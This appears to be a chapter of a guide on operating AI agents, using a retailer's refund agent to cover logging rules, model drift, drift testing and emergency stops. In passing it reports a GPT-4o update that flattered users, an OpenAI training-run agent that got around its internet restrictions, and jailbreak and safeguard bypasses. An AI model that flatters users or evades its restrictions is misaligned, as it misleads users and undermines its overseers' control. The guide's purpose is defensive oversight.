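The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use the system, but only for logs under their control. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

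None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already in use on those dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. It is not obvious from the wording whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change in design.

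The refund agent is probably not high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as Annex III uses. But if the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that could well count as credit assessment. Even then, the companies involved would decide most of what the log contains. Article 12 of the Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

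In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, has been more specific about what to record but less strict. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, suggests that firms might store logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. But FINRA's existing rules on supervision and recordkeeping apply whatever technology a firm uses.

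On 27 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), FINRA followed this with observations from its conversations with firms. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes six types of agent that brokerage firms are beginning to explore, from conversational agents to ones that execute trades. He warns that the outcome of an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace or explain, and that agents may lack the transparency that ordinary supervision assumes. The observations create no new requirements, so a broker whose agent makes an unexplained trade would have to answer for it under rules written for people and conventional software.

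### What full records cost

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a refund contains the customer's name, her order, part of her payment details and whatever she wrote. Some customers will mention an illness or a divorce to explain a late return. Over six months, the retailer would collect about 900,000 customer messages in a second place that thieves can attack. Unless the software removes them first, a full log of an agent's tool calls can also contain passwords, which the thieves in the Drift case were after.

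Data protection law generally requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where that law provides otherwise. A missing row in a hash chain looks like tampering, so when the retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* keeps the row and erases only the personal content. It then marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction as a new entry. Each row stores the personal content in encrypted form, separately from the fact and outcome of the decision. The row's hash covers a hash of the content, not the encrypted content, so the chain still verifies after the erasure. Plain hashes can still expose personal data, because anyone can recover a phone number from one by hashing every possible number until one matches.

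The retailer can also store less from the start. It needs only one copy of each version of the agent's instructions, with the version number in each record, and it can replace card numbers with references to the payment system. It should keep the customer's exact message while a dispute is still possible, because the engineer needs it to rerun the request. If the retailer erases messages after six months and a customer complains in the seventh, it can prove that the agent refused her a refund on 14 October and that nobody has altered the record since, but it can't check whether she had written that the lid was cracked.

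## What happens when the model behind the agent changes?

An agent can start treating customers differently even if nobody at the company has changed it. The model provider may have released a new version of the model, or changed the software that runs the old one. A company can usually find out about a new version and delay switching to it for a while. It normally can't see changes to the provider's software. At Anthropic, such changes made some models' answers worse for weeks before Anthropic found the cause.

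### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

By July 2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4, then the best model in ChatGPT, had got worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested this by giving the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, hardly better than guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

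The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's March version followed it, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version usually skipped the reasoning, answered in four characters on average, and called almost every number composite (not prime).

The first version of the study tested only primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the Princeton study of agents' reliability, criticised this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and that only the guess had changed. Chen and colleagues then added composites and still found a large fall in accuracy. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen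 and colleagues picked composites at random, so many were divisible by 2 or 5, which the March version could spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30.

They argued more broadly that a model's behaviour can change while its abilities stay the same. A model gets most of its abilities from its first, very expensive round of training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Developers regularly do later, cheaper training that affects which of those abilities the model displays.

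In tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed exactly as delivered fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for the code only. When the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The model had become better at programming but less useful to software that ran its output automatically.

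For a company with an agent, the distinction between behaviour and ability is "little comfort", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, because a change in behaviour alone may break its software. In another of the 2023 tests, the models had to answer yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 followed the format 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it had started to capitalise the answer. Suppose the code in the fixed-step refund agent looks for the word "damaged" and a new model writes "Damaged". If the code treats these as different words, every refund request for a cracked kettle goes to a member of staff until somebody notices the problem and an engineer makes the quick fix.

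Changes in a model's output format can also help an agent. One agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia got 1.2% right with GPT-4's March version and 37.8% with the June version. In an example that Chen and colleagues examined, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form that the agent's software couldn't read.

James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Many individual answers can also change while average accuracy changes little. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. If a new model changed 12.2% of refund decisions, 610 customers a day would get a different answer than before.

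The developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he complained that developers had to build on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways" (Willison, 2023). These models are long obsolete and documentation has improved since, but a company that rents a model still depends on what the provider chooses to announce.

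### Five causes of drift

A new model version is only one of the reasons an agent's behaviour can drift.

| Cause | Example at the retailer | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model is stricter about dented boxes | The company, if the model's name changes; otherwise only the provider |
| Changed serving software | The provider installs a faster program for choosing tokens | Only the provider |
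| Edited prompts or tools | The marketing department adds a tool for issuing vouchers | The company, unless a supplier made the edit |
| Accumulated memory | The agent's stored notes come to include a false rule about photographs | The company, if somebody reads the notes |
| Changed inputs | Customers start using chatbots to write their complaints | The company; the provider has little reason to notice |

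The causes need different remedies. Going back to last month's model won't help if the customers have changed, and rewriting the instructions is a poor way to handle a fault on the provider's servers.

If the retailer has kept full records, an engineer can narrow down the cause by rerunning a stored text from March 100 times under the same model name and settings. If the agent refused 5% of the time in March and refuses 30% of the time now, the provider must have changed the model or the software around it, because the instructions, tool descriptions, notes and customer's message are identical. If the agent still refuses about 5% of the time, she should look for the cause at the retailer or among its customers. She can only make this comparison if the retailer also measured the refusal rate in March.

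### Six faults at one provider

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of changes that made its products worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults on Anthropic's servers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Change | Dates | Models affected | Extent, where stated |
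|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 16 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | – |
| Bug in choosing tokens | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | – |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Most users kept the default |
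| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Word limits in the instructions | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one test |

The first of the 2025 faults began when Anthropic's software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers greatly increased the number of misdirected requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too.

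The second fault came from a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. This fault was at least easy to recognise, because someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third was much harder to find. Before the random draw, Anthropic's sampler discards the least likely tokens, and it used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely ones to keep. With some batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. In the earlier kettle example, dropping the payment token would raise the chance of a refusal from 3.5% to about 12%, even though the model's scores would not change.

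Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround, which also happened to hide this bug. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic learned of the problems from its users. Complaints began in early August but looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company didn't start investigating until late August. Its benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and early releases to small groups had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result of a test still looks fine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Three faults were producing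 different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

A retailer using Sonnet 4 would have had about 40 misdirected requests a day at the initial rate of 0.8%, though many of the answers may still have been right. The model's name hadn't changed, so the retailer couldn't have explained the bad answers from its own records. The rate also depended on where the retailer rented the model. Misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither platform.

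Many users suspected that Anthropic was quietly serving a worse model to save money. Anthropic denied this and said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check that claim, but Anthropic's account is specific and embarrassing enough to be fairly convincing.

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the amount of reasoning that Claude Code's models did by default, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change through the program, and they could undo it, but most didn't. Anthropic restored the higher setting after users complained.

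The second change was a mistake. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent had less and less record of why it had taken earlier steps, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Refund conversations often have gaps this long, such as when a customer reads a request for a photograph at breakfast and sends one after work.

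This bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took over a week. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was a sentence in the agent's instructions that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the sentence four days after releasing it. A retailer could easily make the same mistake with its own agent, since "keep emails short" looks harmless.

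Anthropic does not report what share of requests any of the 2026 changes affected. The changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build their own agents, but not companies that called the models directly. An agent built on a toolkit can therefore change when the toolkit changes, even if the company keeps the same model.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users also felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints for weeks.

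We can't tell from two reports by one company how often providers have such faults. Anthropic may have had more than its competitors, or it may have described them more fully. But in both years a provider with plenty of test data and skilled engineers learned from its customers that something was wrong, so a retailer shouldn't assume that its provider will notice a fault first.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

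OpenAI had a different kind of failure in April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive ideas. This was a deliberate update to the model, so the problem wasn't confined to a small share of requests. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

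OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. One suspected cause of the flattery was that the new training gave weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

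OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update was one of five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same model name. An agreeable model is a particular risk for a refund desk, because agreeing with a customer who claims a lid is cracked costs the retailer £45. A test that scores only the politeness of the emails would probably rate the model as improved.

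### Testing on a schedule

The retailer can look for drift by running a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals. For example, it might give the agent the same 200 old requests with known right answers every night, with the payment tool switched off. The requests should include some that previously went wrong.

Suppose the agent gets 190 of the 200 right with one version of the model (95%) and 180 right with the next (90%). A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

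$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}=\frac{0.95-0.90}{\sqrt{2\times0.925\times0.075/200}}\approx1.9$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, $\bar p$ is their average and $n$ is the number of tasks per version. Statisticians usually treat a difference as real if $z$ is above 1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in 20. A value of 1.9 is just below this, but if the drop in the success rate is real, the agent is getting 250 more requests wrong every day.

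With 200 tasks per version, the retailer would miss a fall of this size about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, it needs

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.95\times0.05+0.90\times0.10\,]}{0.05^2}\approx430$$

tasks per version. The 0.84 is what raises the chance of detection to 80%. Smaller falls need far more tasks, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

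This calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated. If the agent did the same 200 tasks both times, the retailer can learn more by counting only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose 13 went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The net loss is still ten, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. With 20 changes for the worse and ten for the better, the net loss would be the same, but the evidence would be much weaker.

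The agent's answers also vary from run to run, so the retailer needs to know how many change when the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues measured this using questions from an opinion survey. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers changed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Most of the difference between months therefore came from the update.

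Testing every night also creates false alarms. At the usual threshold, the retailer would get about 18 a year even if nothing changed. It could reasonably respond to an alarm by repeating the test with more tasks before waking anyone up.

Live requests provide much more data than the fixed tasks. If the agent handles 5,000 requests a day and the share of customers it pays rises from the usual 80% to 83%, that is 150 extra refunds in a day, which is too large a difference to be chance ($z$ is about 3.9). But the cause might be a batch of faulty kettles rather than a change in the agent. The fixed tasks stay the same, so the retailer needs to monitor both to tell a change in the agent from a change in its customers.

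### Comparing the steps as well as the result

An agent can change in a way that doesn't yet affect its results. Suppose the old version looked up the courier's delivery record in 190 of 200 test requests and the new one did so in 120. If every test customer is honest, both versions pay the right people and get the same score. In live use, the new version would more often skip the check that catches people who falsely claim a parcel never arrived.

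The difference in steps is also easier to detect than a small difference in results. For these figures $z$ is about 8.4, so the retailer would have noticed it with far fewer than 200 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues designed their two measures of consistency in actions for repeated runs of one agent, but a company can also use them to compare runs before and after an update.

A changed sequence of steps isn't necessarily worse. The new model might have stopped looking up a record it never needed. Somebody has to read a few of the runs to decide whether the change is a problem. Checking the steps would also have been a better way to find Anthropic's 2025 faults than checking final scores, because an agent that makes a mistake and then recovers takes more steps than usual.

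### Is it still the same model?

A company may also want to know whether the provider has changed anything. It can test this without refund requests, because a different model will almost always give slightly different probabilities to the possible next tokens. The company sends a few short prompts many times, counts the answers, then repeats this later and compares the counts.

For example, a prompt might ask for a random choice between two words. If the model picked the first word 500 times out of 1,000 in January and 560 times in February, $z$ is about 2.7, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The best prompts are ones where the top answers are about equally likely, because even a small change in the model's scores then shifts the counts. This method depends on random draws, so it suits the newer models that don't let customers turn the temperature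 down. It costs more with a model that always reasons before it answers, since each one-word answer may come with hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a more general version that compares whole passages of text. They applied it to 31 services that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models, whose original weights anyone can download for comparison. Eleven of the services produced text that differed measurably from the original model's. They may have had acceptable reasons, such as compressing the model to run it more cheaply, but their customers were not getting exactly the model advertised.

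Such a test can't show whether refunds have got better or worse. It will also miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests. At the initial rate of Anthropic's first fault, about eight of 1,000 test prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to shift the counts noticeably. The test is mainly useful as a cheap way to tell when to run the full set of refund tests.

Monitoring also has to change when the agent does. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, published examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. The poor examples included firms that did not adapt their monitoring as their AI systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A retailer that gave its agent the voucher tool, for example, would need to add vouchers to its nightly tests.

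### Staying on one version

Many providers let companies choose a dated version of a model instead of a general name that always points to the latest one. Engineers call this pinning. It gives the retailer time to test a new version before its customers use it, and it makes a change of model at least a decision that somebody made and recorded.

Pinning protects only against the first cause of drift. Anthropic's 2025 faults affected models whose names and versions stayed the same, because the faults were in the infrastructure around them. The retailer's tools, the agent's memory and the customers can also change while the model is pinned.

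Access to a fixed model version is temporary, because keeping old models running costs the provider money. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought made it hard to build reliable products on them. By 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice for fully released OpenAI models on its cloud service and 30 days for previews. Providers can revise these terms, so a company should check the current terms for its model.

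Sixty days' notice is enough for one refund agent. In shadow mode, the retailer can collect 30,000 comparisons in six days, which leaves several weeks to correct the instructions and test again. It will probably need to, because instructions that suit one model may not suit the next. Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before it released Opus 4.7, which tended to produce longer answers than its predecessor. A bank with 50 agents on the same model would have to test and adjust more than one every working day, so it should start before the notice arrives. For each agent, the count $n$ in the upper bound of $3/n$ on the failure rate also restarts from zero.

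### When the old version is the bigger risk

A company may want to keep a model it has tested thoroughly for as long as the provider allows, but this gives attackers longer to study the model, and newer models often resist attacks better. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safety training, with 100 questions the models were supposed to refuse. GPT-4's March version answered 78% of them and its June version 31%. A company that stayed with the March version because its code ran without changes would have kept the more vulnerable model.

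More recent models show the same pattern for prompt injection, which succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. But newer versions don't always improve. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, it answered 2% of them in March and 8% in June.

The retailer's choice depends mostly on what the agent can do if it goes wrong. If the payment system caps every refund at £100, an attack on the older model costs little, and a few more weeks of testing are probably worthwhile. If the agent can read every customer's record, the retailer should move sooner to a model that resists attacks better, and should remove that access even sooner.

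### Going back

The Financial Stability Board warned in its June 2026 draft that performance may degrade when a model's version changes. A company that finds a fault after an update will want to return to the previous version, but the Board also warned that rollback can be "challenging (or impossible)" for some AI systems.

The simplest obstacle to switching back is that the old model may no longer be available to customers. This is a good reason to move early in the notice period, while both versions are available. If the retailer switches on the last day and finds the next day that the new model refuses every wedding present, it can't return to the old one.

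An agent with a memory is harder to restore. Suppose the new model spends two weeks adding notes to customers' records, including a mistaken one that a certain courier never damages parcels. If the retailer then brings back the old model, that model will read the note and may refuse the same customers. The retailer would also have to restore the memory from a copy made before the update, losing two weeks of correct notes along with the wrong one. It can avoid some of this loss by recording which version wrote each note.

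Tools and instructions can cause the same problem. If an engineer has rewritten the instructions for the new model, switching back to the old model means restoring the old instructions too. The retailer should therefore save the model version, instructions, tool descriptions and settings together as one release, and test switching back before it needs to. Switching back will restore the old behaviour for future customers, but it won't recover refunds already paid under the new release.

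## How does a business keep running when an agent or its supplier fails?

To keep running, a business has to be able to stop a harmful agent within minutes and do the agent's work some other way when the model is unavailable. Only a minority of surveyed companies can stop an agent that quickly. Companies usually prepare for an unavailable model by renting a second one from another provider, but a single fault can cut off both providers. For a refund desk, a web form and some trained clerks may be a more useful backup.

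Operational resilience is the ability to keep an important service within tolerable limits during a disruption and to restore it afterwards. At the retailer, the important service is refunding customers who are owed money. The agent is only one way of providing that service, which can continue without it if clerks take over. The service can also fail while the agent is working, for example when the payment system is down.

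The retailer then decides how much disruption it can tolerate. In the UK, a shop has 14 days to pay a refund once it has agreed that the customer is entitled to one. Customers will start complaining well before that, so the retailer might set a limit of three days. It might also limit wrong payments from any one fault to £20,000, because an agent that instantly paid everyone who wrote in would still meet the time limit.

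Next, the business tests itself against severe but plausible failures. The model might become unavailable without notice on the first working day after Christmas, or the agent might start paying everyone at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. The business will learn more from switching the agent off on an ordinary working day and timing what happens than from a written plan.

### An agent that does harm quickly

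When an agent keeps running and makes the same costly mistake again and again, the loss is roughly

$$\text{loss} = a \times c \times (t_d + t_s)$$

where $a$ is the number of wrong refunds a minute, $c$ is their average cost, $t_d$ is the number of minutes until somebody or something detects the fault, and $t_s$ is the number of minutes it then takes to stop the agent.

Suppose the payment system starts returning an error each time it pays a refund. The order record still shows no refund, so the agent tries again. If this produces 60 duplicate refunds a minute at £45 each, the retailer loses £2,700 a minute.

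| Controls | Wrong refunds a minute | Minutes to detect and stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; staff notice after four hours | 60 | 240 + 10 | £675,000 |
| Limit of 10 refunds a minute | 10 | 240 + 10 | £112,500 |
| Automatic alarm, stop by hand | 60 | 5 + 10 | £40,500 |
| Automatic alarm and automatic stop | 60 | 5 + 0 | £13,500 |
| Rate limit and automatic stop | 10 | 5 + 0 | £2,250 |

Only the two versions with an automatic stop stay within the £20,000 limit. The rate limit would rarely interfere with ordinary work. If the agent pays 80% of its 5,000 daily requests, it makes fewer than three payments a minute on average.

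The £100 cap on each payment reduces $c$ only when a fault inflates the amounts, so it doesn't help here, where every wrong refund is for £45. A daily limit on total refunds has to be higher than an ordinary day's refunds, which would be £180,000 for 4,000 kettles. If the limit were £250,000, the fault could run for an hour and a half before reaching it. An hourly limit of £30,000 would cut that to 11 minutes.

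A staged release reduces $a$ when new faults are most likely, because a new version that handles 1% of requests can make only about 1% of the mistakes. The retailer can also make payments reversible by holding each one for 30 minutes before the money leaves. If it detects the fault and stops the agent within 15 minutes, it can cancel every wrong refund and lose nothing. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days to arrive. The retailer can also delay emails, which it cannot take back once sent.

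A single action by an agent can do all its damage before any alarm could help, as when PocketOS lost its database in seconds. The retailer needs backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, and it should practise restoring them. If the backups run nightly, it could still lose up to a day's records.

A slow fault can be just as expensive. If the agent pays 150 extra customers a day and nobody notices for 100 days, the loss is again £675,000. These payments would never reach a per-minute limit, so the retailer has to rely on monitoring for drift.

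### Can companies stop their agents in time?

Only 17.5% of Salt's respondents could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly in live use, ITPro reports. Most could intervene only by hand or by taking the whole application offline. In EMA's survey, 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work, according to Infosecurity Magazine. EMA's figure may be higher because containing one action, such as a single payment, is easier than stopping an agent. Both figures would place most companies closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

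The Paypers reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, 38% of respondents require a person's approval when an agent exceeds its scope, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically. A log entry doesn't reduce the loss until somebody reads it.

An alarm is also of limited use if nobody is sure how to respond. On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the restrictions on its internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how the run failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In the retailer's example, a delay that long would cost £405,000.

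The retailer should therefore test the automatic stop as well as the alarm, and tell whoever is on duty that they may switch the agent off without asking. The stop should cancel the payment login, because a message telling the LLM to stop is only more text in its input, as Jason Lemkin's code freeze instruction was.

Stopping the agent by mistake for an hour delays about 200 requests, all of which it can still handle within three days, so the retailer can set a sensitive alarm. A bank whose agent approves card payments while customers wait at the till would need an alarm that goes off by mistake less often, and would probably suffer larger losses as a result.

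### What a sudden stop leaves behind

If each run takes a minute, three or four refunds are in progress at any moment. When the retailer cuts the agent off, the agent may have already paid one of those customers without recording the payment on her order. After a restart, it looks up the order, finds no refund and pays her again.

A database avoids this problem with a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. The retailer can't put a whole refund into one transaction, because the payments, order records and emails are in separate systems. Instead, its software can give each refund a unique number before the first attempt, and the payment system can reject any second payment with that number. This would also have prevented the repeated payments in the example above. If the software records each step before trying it, a clerk can find the unfinished refunds and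 complete them by hand.

Automatic retries can make a small fault much bigger. If the agent tries a failed payment three times, its payment tool tries each of those three times, and the bank connection does the same, one refund can produce 27 attempts. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase suggests that firms assess whether an agent can recognise such conditions, avoid compounding retries and enter a "controlled failure mode". In this mode, the refund agent could stop making payments and put every open request on a clerk's list. Ordinary code can trigger this mode by counting errors, so the retailer doesn't have to depend on the LLM to recognise that something is wrong.

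Connected agents are harder to stop cleanly. Suppose the refund agent wrongly records 300 kettles as damaged. A stock agent reads those records and withdraws the kettle from sale, another agent bills the manufacturer for 300 faulty units, and a third sends apology vouchers to everyone who bought one. These three agents have each handled their own task correctly. Stopping the refund agent doesn't stop the others, and correcting its records doesn't cancel the vouchers. Many of Salt's respondents have agents linked in ways that no single team designed, so they may not know which other agents to stop.

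The retailer can limit the spread by making agents check one another's information against a separate source. Before billing the manufacturer, for example, software could compare the number of damage reports with the number of kettles returned to the warehouse. The retailer can also put a person between agents wherever one record would trigger many actions. JPMorgan Chase similarly suggests that agents should not automatically trust other agents.

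### Agents that nobody switched off

An agent can still do harm after a company stops using it. The Paypers reports that only 21% of the alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. As a result, old agents keep their permissions and credentials, which the alliance calls "retirement debt".

EMA found a similar problem with trials. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped indefinitely or for good, and security concerns were a major factor in nearly half of those cases. Many agents from the stopped pilots still had credentials and access to live systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

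Probably nobody is watching such an agent, so a thief could use its stolen login for a long time. To retire the refund agent, the retailer would cancel its credentials, remove its scheduled jobs, redirect any agents that call it, and keep its logs for as long as disputes are possible. People forget to do this, so it helps if credentials expire every 90 days unless a named owner renews them.

### When the model disappears

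Providers usually announce the retirement of a model weeks ahead, but a model can also suddenly become unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, both inside and outside the country. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

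The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because less capable models could find the same weaknesses, but customers lost access whether or not that is correct.

A careful retailer would probably have lost nothing, because three days is too short to test a new model and move a live service to it. Companies whose software adopts the latest model automatically are more exposed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised customers to check their model names, aliases and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to a suspended model. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available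 throughout.

Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding work more often than before. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a coding agent built on Fable 5 could now get some answers from a different model.

Customers of Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS deletion, had much more warning. SpaceX bought Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to the tool on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed.

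OpenAI never cut the access. On 12 November it extended the arrangement without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, by which time SpaceX had renamed the tool. Customers still had three months of uncertainty, and OpenAI had said Cursor would get none of its new models in the meantime.

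They could have kept some access by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own key in Cursor. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not have worked for background agents or automations, which run without a person present. Cursor's co-founder said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of the tool's model traffic, though he had a reason to play down the loss. A company whose unattended process relied on OpenAI's models would have had to rebuild or retest it because of a dispute between two suppliers. Companies may want to ask a supplier how much notice its own model provider has to give.

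Ordinary outages are shorter but come without notice. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. A change to a database's permissions had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software reads, which made the software crash. The worst disruption lasted about three hours, and the last effects ended after nearly six. About 1,250 customers contact the refund agent in six hours, and they could all wait, since the tolerance is three days.

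A provider's safety measures can also interrupt a single task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but when a company's own software calls the model, the task stops. If that happens between the payment and the update of the order record, the retailer has another half-finished refund to sort out.

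It is unclear whether OpenAI's pause in September stopped any customers' agents. After the escape from the training run, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, so taken literally the pause could cover customers' agents as well as OpenAI's own. A company that depended on one of those models would have had good reason to ask whether the pause applied to it.

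### How much a second provider helps

A fallback has to match the failure.

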